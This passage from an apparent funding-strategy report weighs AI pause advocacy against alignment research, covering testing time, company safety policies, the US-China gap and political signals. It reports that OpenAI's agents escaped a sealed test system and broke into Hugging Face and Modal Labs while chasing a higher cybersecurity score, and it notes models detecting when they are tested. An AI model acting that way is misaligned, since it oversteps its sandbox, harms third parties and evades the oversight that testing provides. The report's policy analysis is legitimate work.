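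Players who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything they earned in the game, depending on their group. Choosing Unsafe in only half the rounds halved that chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60% (the standardised difference was −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). Their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the others by about 0.3, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, people played less safely at the higher risks, but the regression estimates indicate that they played more safely.

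The other findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest is that players copied each other. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the main regressions. In the preregistered regression, they were about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. In one regression, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but only when both players had just chosen Safe. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out first-round choices, and a simpler regression gave the opposite sign. The participants also risked only their own winnings, whereas a real AI disaster would hurt everyone.

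The copying result is more useful to a funder. It suggests that one company openly abandoning a precaution is a worse sign for voluntary restraint than a company falling a few weeks behind.

### The gap between leading companies

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it a convenient measure of who is ahead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to Epoch AI, eight points have corresponded to about four months of progress since the start of 2026, so OpenAI's lead was roughly one month. In November the companies' newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, held the top two places.

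The ranking of models depends on the task. On software engineering, Lee puts Fable 5.1 ahead, 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November but rated it poor at software engineering. A company could lead on the overall index and still be behind in the skill that most speeds up AI research.

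A narrow gap should make voluntary restraint less likely if Decker is right that companies can take precautions only while they have a lead. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that are level can pace together, so a narrow gap may not reduce restraint. The gap would also shrink if the leader had stopped to wait. The fund's staff should therefore find out why a gap has changed before they adjust Δp.

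### Release dates and testing time

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within 12 weeks, by November 26, Kan and colleagues had tested its successor. Their review also covered new models from Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies.

The interval between releases is easy to measure, but it can be a misleading guide to the speed of progress because a company can split the same year's progress into three releases or six. Fast releases leave researchers less time to study each model before the next one replaces it, which makes slower alignment projects less useful. But frequent small steps may be safer than rare large ones, as Scott Alexander's case for gradual progress implies. Points gained per month on a capability index would measure speed better, although no public index includes the models that companies keep to themselves.

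The time outside testers get is a more useful measure for a funder, because a company that cuts it is giving up a precaution. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. Many worked through a single shared connection with usage limits, so they couldn't run large tests even in the time they had. Good tests had also become expensive. One evaluation company wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

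These reports come from a handful of testers, who depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Nobody publishes a regular count of testing days, so the fund would probably have to pay someone to collect one. A shorter testing period before release could be harmless if companies moved the tests earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks they should, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing.

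Less testing lowers a0 because dangerous abilities are more likely to go unnoticed. That makes both kinds of work more valuable. Advocates can ask for a minimum testing period, which is a much smaller request than a halt, and researchers can build faster tests. But models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which complicates the case for funding better tests.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

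The large AI companies publish policies on the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Revisions in 2025 and 2026 made several of these commitments depend on what competitors do.

Since revising its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. When Google DeepMind revised its policy in February 2025, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would protect society only if all relevant developers did something similar. Anthropic originally promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower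 promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

OpenAI's clause resembles a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han call Conditionally Safe, in which a player starts safely and then copies the rival. They simulated players who imitate successful strategies. With strong imitation and few random changes, this strategy dominated only when the maximum risk was 90%. At 60%, the winning strategy started unsafely and then copied the rival. If companies behave similarly, a promise to match rivals will hold only if the companies themselves expect to lose a lot from an accident.

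Anthropic's clause resembles the leader's role in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. But the clause may never apply, because when two companies are a month apart and each is ahead at something, both can sincerely believe they aren't the leader.

Such clauses lower the chance that any company will stop alone. They may still raise Δp for a rule that covers every company, because a company that says it would do more if its rivals did gives lawmakers an argument for binding them all. A funder should therefore check whether each policy change commits the company to more or less, and whether the company has kept or used the clause in practice. The number of revisions means little, because a company can publish a longer and more detailed policy that commits it to less.

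### The US lead over China

Chinese companies' best-known models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days such models took to match the best proprietary models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one was 177 days behind. By Epoch AI's measure, the most capable open-weight models since January have lagged by about four months on average.

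The answer depends on the skill and the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed. Comparisons of open-weight models also leave out closed Chinese models. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the United States, which has bet on the most advanced models, may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. If so, a lead in the best model measures only part of the contest.

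In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that funders should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, even if a short lag seems to leave little room for a slowdown. Some of China's capability comes from its own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is fairly easy to reduce.

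Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies could move at only 40% of their present speed without American help. The real figure is uncertain. If American companies paused and also cut off that help, Chinese companies would take about 230 days to close the 93-day gap. If American companies paused but left their existing models easy to copy, Chinese companies might catch up quickly and then struggle to go further. A small gap could therefore mean either that China is a strong independent competitor, which makes a US-only pause less useful, or that it closely follows the United States, which makes such a pause more useful.

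Computing capacity gives a different picture from model scores. In Epoch AI's 2025 database of large AI computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the recorded performance and China about 15%. The database covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and a chip's location doesn't show who rents it. A large American advantage would give the United States more time to slow down on its own. It would also give China more reason to want an agreement and American leaders less reason to offer one, so its effect on the chance of a worldwide halt is unclear.

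US policy has not consistently protected this advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do this.

### Investment

In February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned roughly $650bn of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres for AI. Plans can change, and the total includes ordinary cloud computing. Revenue helps show whether companies are investing to meet customer demand or to keep up with rivals. By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65bn. Companies with that much demand would probably build many data centres even if they had no rivals.

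More investment usually means more computing power and faster progress, which leaves less time for alignment. It also gives companies more to lose from a halt and more money to spend on opposing one, so it may lower Δp. But the extra computing power can also run safety experiments, and larger data centres are easier for voters and inspectors to notice.

A fall in investment is also hard to interpret. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that cheap open models will destroy the leading companies' profit margins. If that happened, AI development might slow even without advocacy, and pause campaigns would then add less.

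### How much AI research AI does

AI that does AI research could shorten the time left more than any other change described here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and reviewed by people, calls it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. The report suggests that governments rethink their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. It gives no method for calculating that percentage, which might refer to hours, tasks, lines of code or discoveries.

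AI companies know much more than outsiders do about their own use of AI, but they have reasons to exaggerate it to investors and play it down to regulators. This makes their statements hard to interpret. For example, Latent Space, an AI engineering newsletter, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. That is evidence of a change in how OpenAI works, but it doesn't show what share of the research AI does, and "intern" could describe a wide range of ability.

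High benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring how much research AI has automated. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two top-scoring models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result doesn't show that automation is low, because a model can speed up research without replacing anyone.

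A rising share strengthens the case for quick pause advocacy while it is still low, but weakens the case for seeking a brief halt once it is high. In Gan's model, an early pause is worth most and a short, late one can do slight harm. The effect on alignment research is also mixed. Researchers have less time, but they can get more done with AI, and Resolution already plans to use it for part of its theoretical reasoning. Long training programmes for new researchers lose more from this change than projects that can turn extra computing power into results within months.

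### Whether "race" is the right description

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line. The country with the better system gains a temporary advantage, which it could make permanent only by crippling its rival. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so moving faster often speeds up competitors too. OpenAI revealed little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it released the model in September 2024. The release still showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Customers also switch easily between models, which limits the commercial reward for being first.

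Rendall and colleagues don't see China publicly acting as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was.

AI that improves itself is the main exception, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. If each generation of AI quickly built a much better one, a small lead could grow into a lasting one. They expect limits on hardware and electricity to prevent this, and they think rivals would catch up once their own systems reached the same stage. Nobody can yet be sure, which is another reason to track how much AI research is automated.

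The lack of a finish line doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies without a finish line still race when the hazard is low, because being more capable is profitable at every moment. But the objection does change how to interpret the readings. A narrow gap may show only that ideas spread quickly, and frequent releases and heavy investment are normal in any growing industry. Shorter testing times and weaker safety promises are better evidence of a race, because they mean companies are giving up things they used to consider necessary.

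If Arbel and Tokson are right, pause advocates also have a better argument than the one they usually make. A country that pauses would lose a temporary advantage, which matters much less than losing a contest that can be won only once.

### Three combinations of readings

The illustrative fund can put possible combinations into its formula. The first row below repeats its starting estimates, and the others are equally invented.

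| Illustrative case | Rise in p from $10m of advocacy (points) | a1 − a0 (points) | Gain from advocacy (points) | Gain from alignment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 0.18 | 40 | 0.072 | 0.047 |
| Less testing, but companies offer to slow together | 0.18 | 50 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Late automation and an independent Chinese competitor | 0.08 | 15 | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| Faster releases, more investment and a narrower gap | 0.14 | 50 | 0.070 | 0.046 |

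In the case that favours advocacy, outside testers get a few days, the leading companies are about a month apart, and each has said publicly that it would slow down if the others had to. AI does a growing share of research but is still far from doing most of it. Without a delay, less testing makes the outcome worse, and researchers have less time to improve it. Δp doesn't fall, because the companies' statements describe an obstacle that a law or a verified agreement could remove. The gain from advocacy is more than twice the gain from alignment.

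Alignment research does better than advocacy when AI already does most AI research, Chinese companies have nearly caught up using their own chips and ideas, and the leading companies have withdrawn their offers to slow down. A halt would then come late and probably leave out an important competitor, so it would improve the odds by only 15 points. Advocacy is also less likely to produce one. Alignment research keeps its original return only if researchers can use the new AI systems to get results in the time left. If they can't, its return falls too, and the fund would have to compare two very small returns.

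The last row combines the three readings that appear most often in news about the race. Companies release models faster, invest more and close the gap between them, while testing times and safety policies stay the same. Voluntary restraint becomes somewhat less likely and a delay somewhat more valuable. Alignment researchers lose time but gain better tools. Advocacy remains about 50% ahead, so the fund has no reason to move money.

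## What political openness and enforceability say about each kind of work

Race indicators are not enough to decide how to divide money between pause advocacy and alignment research, because they don't measure whether the government is willing to act. On November 3, 2026, American voters changed control of both houses of Congress. The election changed the prospects for AI legislation, even though the leading models, the gap between them and the supply of chips were the same the next morning.

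Politics affects the comparison mainly through Δp, the amount that extra advocacy adds to the probability of effective delay. Advocacy is worth funding only in a responsive state, when more of it would still change that probability. A government can be so hostile that another campaign would change little, or so committed that it would act without one. Suppose that in either case $10m of advocacy adds 0.02 points to p instead of 0.18. In the illustrative fund, the gain from advocacy then falls from 0.072 to 0.008 points, well below what alignment research would add. News that politicians are warming to the cause can therefore be a reason to spend more on advocacy, if a hostile government has become responsive, or less, if the government would now act anyway.

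### The Hugging Face breach and the employees' letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a sealed test system, reached the internet and broken into the computers of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.

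A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked for the option to slow down later, without asking anyone to slow down yet.

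No campaign caused the breach, and OpenAI interrupted its training without a law requiring it. Axios also traces the growing demand for government action to a series of disclosures by the companies themselves, starting in April. This suggests the cause was advancing without extra advocacy. The letter is weak evidence of commitment because most signatories risked little, given that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it and OpenAI helped shape its wording. But somebody still has to develop the tools the letter asks for, and officials may look for proposals only briefly after an incident.

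### Amodei's call and his legislative plan

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress, giving two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

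Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. It points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial interest in how any slowdown worked.

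At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

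Calling a pause "infeasible" means that p is low, which does not by itself make advocacy a poor use of money. "Undesirable" is a claim about a1 − a0, the amount by which delay improves the odds, and here Amodei is closer to the pause advocates than he sounds. In September he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He disagrees with pause advocates about whether developers should stop to gain that time, and about what China would do meanwhile.

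Some critics find even Amodei's version of slowing down far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he had read Amodei as offering to slow to about 50 km/h, but he revised the figure to 85 after Anthropic committed to a 14-day waiting period. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

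Amodei's plan lowers the value of funding another campaign for risk assessments or outside testing, because the head of a leading company is already asking for them. It doesn't lower the value of campaigning for a halt, which he opposes. His opposition may even make a halt harder to win, since a lawmaker can now cite a company leader known for taking the danger seriously when refusing one.

### Statements and costly actions

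Commitments are easiest to make when nobody enforces them. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House that called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

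OpenAI's interrupted training is better evidence, because losing training time can set a company back in a close race. The company also postponed its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30bn from private investors at the same time, so it may have given up little by postponing. Anthropic has accepted the 14-day wait and let in embedded evaluators, whose findings could embarrass it. All of these steps are small compared with a long halt. They were also voluntary, and nothing stops the companies from reversing them if a competitor pulls ahead.

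It helps a funder to know why a company took each step. More advocacy might have added little if managers acted because an accident frightened them, but if employees or customers pushed them to act, similar pressure might work again.

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25m donation to a campaign group opposed to AI regulation after a backlash from OpenAI staff. Hashim and Irwin credit the backlash partly to reporting by their own publication, Transformer, so they are not neutral. Even so, a little journalism and pressure from staff seem to have cost the group almost as much money as the illustrative fund spends on advocacy in a year.

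### Voters and campaign money

The group that lost Brockman's donation, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, an organisation that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. It started with more than $100m from technology investors and executives. By October it had reported a quarter with no new donations and had spent $8.2m against Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate known for championing AI regulation. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

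By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3m. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, attributes $27.9m of this to the industry's side and $44.4m to groups that campaign for AI safety or against the power of AI companies. Two of these groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. That record probably overstates their influence, because Democrats won almost everywhere and Tomorrow Together had attacked Republicans in close races. Without similar races in which the groups spent nothing, nobody can tell how many of the 11 would have lost anyway.

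In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since voters may call several issues major and still support their usual party. The poll combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence, and had no question about a halt.

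Voters acted most clearly at the local level, where 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, across 10 states, went against the industry. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary building bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. Such bans could slow AI more than anything the companies have promised. But they are a poor guide to the return on pause advocacy, because voters mostly passed them without being asked to prevent superintelligence. They also cover only some American towns. If companies built abroad instead, the result would resemble the partial pause that Nora Belrose warned about.

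A ban also has support, but less of it. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. Bernie Sanders had announced his bill the month before. Calling for a ban in a contested election is riskier than asking for "guardrails", so more candidates doing it would be good evidence that a halt is becoming politically possible.

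### What the new Congress can and can't do

Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts in the 2026 midterms. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, expects them to use investigations, spending negotiations and legislation against the administration. Investigations don't need the president's agreement, so advocates can probably get hearings on AI risk much more easily than before.

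Laws are harder to get. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and then the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With those numbers, even if every Democrat voted for a halt, overriding Trump's veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

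Hashim is probably right that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but that judgment is mainly about regulation. The remaining obstacles to a halt are Republicans and the White House, and more briefings for sympathetic Democrats would do little about either. There are some openings with both. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, and Leading the Future still spent $200,000 supporting him. In October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risks, including losing control of models. Advocates and alignment researchers could both try to influence that report.

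State governments offer another route. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and in October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to minors. Leading the Future wants a single federal law that would stop states from making their own rules (preemption). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and would accept only very narrow preemption.

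Preemption could suddenly make a state campaign worthless, so a fund that pays for state advocacy should treat a strong preemption bill as a reason to move that money, probably into opposing the bill first. Even without preemption, state rules can't produce a worldwide halt. They help with prevention by making companies disclose incidents, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that one disclosure can change a lot.

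### When powerful allies make extra advocacy worth less

Success can lower the marginal return to advocacy because large allies add money, which makes the fund's next $10m a smaller share of the total. But those allies may also raise p, which can make further advocacy more effective.

Suppose, for illustration, that the effect of advocacy depends on the percentage by which it increases total spending on the cause, and that going from $30m to $40m multiplies the odds of delay by 1.02, as in the earlier example. If companies and campaign groups add $90m a year to the original $30m, the fund's next $10m increases the total by 8% instead of 33%, and its effect on the odds is only about 28% as strong.

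| Illustrative case | Rise in p from the fund's next $10m (points) | Break-even rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No allies, p = 10% | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| $90m from allies, p still 10% | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| $90m from allies, p = 30% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| $90m from allies, p = 90% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The fund should leave advocacy if its allies spend heavily and achieve little, because its own money would probably achieve little too. If they raise p to 30%, advocacy still has a slightly higher return than alignment. At 90%, the fund can move money to alignment because the campaign is nearly won, though the two returns are close enough that a small error in either estimate would reverse that decision.

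Before using a calculation like this, the staff must decide which cause the allies have joined. Most of the new money and nearly all the support from company leaders goes to regulation or pacing. The $44.4m from safety and populist super PACs is more than five times the 2026 budget of MIRI, which campaigns for a halt. A fund that pays for general AI regulation now has many more wealthy allies than one that pays for a verified international halt. Neither Amodei's proposals nor the White House accord would bring about such a halt.

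Campaigns for a halt may help moderate proposals pass by making them look modest, and a law that requires testing and embedded evaluators would make a later halt easier to enforce. Advocacy groups can reasonably claim some credit for both effects, but nobody has measured either one. A funder who counted them generously could justify almost any campaign.

### What an agreement with China would have to verify

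A halt improves the odds only if it holds. Let s be the probability that governments sign an agreement, and e the probability that the agreement then holds well enough and long enough to count as effective delay. If an international agreement is the only route to effective delay,

p = s·e

Suppose s is 20% and e is 50%, so the illustrative fund starts with p at 10%. If $10m of advocacy raises s by 0.36 points, it raises p by 0.18 points. But if e is only 10%, the same rise in s raises p by less than 0.04 points, and the gain from advocacy falls to about 0.014 points. With these figures, advocacy beats alignment only if e, the chance that a signed agreement holds, is at least about one in three.

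Each government would need to know that the other was not training a powerful model in secret. In 2025, MIRI researchers published one of the draft agreements that Lifland recommends. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Because the two sides don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The researchers thought this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time, but warned that better methods of developing AI could weaken it. If a dangerous model can be trained with fewer chips each year, inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller sites.

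Chips are easier to monitor than research. Large data centres need a great deal of power and equipment, so a government would struggle to hide many of them. It is harder to establish what a declared data centre is doing, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model, and neither country will want foreign inspectors to see its software. Research is harder still to monitor, since a few people with a good idea can work without a facility large enough for satellites to detect.

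Amodei's waiting period would be especially difficult to check from outside, because it restricts how a company's own staff use a model they already have. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. This arrangement might work in American companies, but it's hard to imagine China or the United States letting the other's evaluators into its leading laboratories on the same terms.

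The choice of limit matters too. Amodei would block models that present an unacceptable risk, but Lifland points out that the science of risk assessment can't yet prevent disputes over such judgments. He prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development. Rival governments could probably agree more easily on a count of chips than on whether a model is dangerous, although they would still have to agree on which uses qualify as research.

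### Signals from Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

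The plans became more specific in November. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the new dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries.

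Neither government has agreed to limit the training of AI models. The military promise requires little of either side and would be very hard for an outsider to check. Even the alert channel is unfinished. A week after Bessent described it, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel is still useful evidence, because two governments that can't agree on what counts as a serious incident are unlikely to agree on which training runs to forbid.

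Chip restrictions improve the prospects of an agreement by giving the United States something to offer, but they may also harm them by convincing China that the real aim is to hold it back. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence and is trying to build its own. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in this. If China succeeds, American suppliers' sales records will be much less useful for estimating how many chips it has, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

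Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published procedure for incident alerts would modestly improve the outlook for an agreement. An exchange of technical experts to discuss how to check data centres would be a much better sign. The illustrative fund would learn almost nothing new from another warm joint statement.

### Technical work that either budget could pay for

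Verification research doesn't fit neatly into either budget, but it can be the best use of the next $10m. If s is 20% and the money raises e by one percentage point, p rises by 0.2 points, slightly more than the illustrative fund expects from advocacy. If s is 2%, the same research raises p by 0.02 points. Verification research is therefore much more valuable when politicians are already interested, unless it also makes them more willing to sign.

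Technical work on verification may well make governments more open to a pause. Amodei says the difficulty of verifying compliance is a serious obstacle to global coordination, and the employees' letter calls for technical tools as well as political ones. If a government's own experts say they couldn't check compliance, it has a legitimate reason to refuse. A working demonstration of verification would remove that reason, but more briefings would not.

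Several missing pieces would suit a funder who normally pays for technical research:

- Methods for confirming where a chip is, which could serve export controls as well as a treaty. The Chip Security bill, one of three export-control bills that Amodei supports, would have required something similar when its sponsors introduced it in 2025.
- Ways to show that a data centre is serving customers and not training a forbidden model, without revealing its owner's software or data.
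- Tests of dangerous capabilities that American and Chinese laboratories can both run and get the same answer. The two governments have already said they will exchange testing methods, so researchers might find users for this work quickly.

An advocacy funder could pay lawyers and former diplomats to draft inspection rules, define a reportable incident and discuss both with Chinese counterparts. This would cost less than $50m a year, but it requires people who understand both chips and treaties. Such people are hard to find at short notice, so a fund that waits until leaders are ready to negotiate will probably start too late.

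## Turning readings into a threshold

Nobody can directly observe whether the world is in the responsive state. The fund's staff can only estimate the probability that it is, q, from signs such as hearings, bills and speeches. (The earlier discussion of partial pauses used q for something else.) This probability differs from p, the probability of effective delay. The staff could put q at 30% and p at 10%, because a government that advocates can influence may still decide not to act.

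### Updating q

Suppose the staff start with q at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. They decide in advance what would count as visible progress, such as a hearing on a halt or a first Republican co-sponsor for a ban. They also write down how likely a quarter without any progress would be: 85% if the state is responsive and 95% if it isn't. All these figures are illustrative. After a quiet quarter, the staff calculate

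new odds = old odds × (0.85 ÷ 0.95)

The ratio in brackets, about 0.89, is a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the staff's observations were under each of the two possibilities. A ratio close to 1 means the reading barely changes q. One quiet quarter lowers q from 30% to 27.7%. Four lower it to about 22%, and five to just under 20%.

A quarter with visible progress changes q much more than a quiet one. Such a quarter has a probability of 15% in the responsive state and 5% otherwise, so it triples the odds and raises q from 30% to 56%. It would then take almost ten quiet quarters to bring q back to 30%.

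### The break-even value of q

Suppose $10m of advocacy adds 0.59 points to p in the responsive state and nothing otherwise. With q at 30%, the expected rise is about 0.18 points, the fund's original estimate. Advocacy matches alignment when the expected rise is about 0.12 points, or 20% of 0.59. So the fund should move its next $10m to alignment when q falls below about 20%, as it does after five quiet quarters.

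The costs of the two possible mistakes lead to the same figure. In the responsive state, $10m of advocacy raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.59 × 0.4 = 0.236 points. If the fund wrongly leaves, it gets only the 0.047 points from alignment and loses 0.189. If it wrongly stays in an unresponsive state, it loses the 0.047 points that alignment would have added. Leaving wrongly is about four times as costly, so

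break-even q = 0.047 ÷ (0.047 + 0.189) ≈ 20%

A board may find this version easier to discuss, because its members can ask how many times worse it would be to abandon a winnable campaign than to pay for a hopeless one. If they settle on nine times, the break-even is 10%.

Political readings mostly change q, while race readings mostly change the break-even. In the earlier case of reduced testing, where a delay would improve the odds by 50 points and $10m of alignment research would add only 0.038, the break-even falls to 13%. If a delay would improve the odds by only 15 points, the break-even rises to 53%, and a fund with q at 30% should move the money to alignment research without waiting for bad political news.

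The number of quiet quarters the fund should tolerate depends heavily on the staff's initial guesses.

| Starting q (illustrative) | Chance of a quiet quarter if responsive | Chance if not | Quiet quarters until q is below break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 95% | 5 |
| 30% | 92% | 95% | 17 |
| 30% | 75% | 95% | 3 |
| 25% | 85% | 95% | 3 |
| 40% | 85% | 95% | 9 |

Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the second column should be 85% or 92%, and the difference is worth three years of funding. The staff should settle these guesses before the first reading, when nobody knows which answer the guesses will favour.

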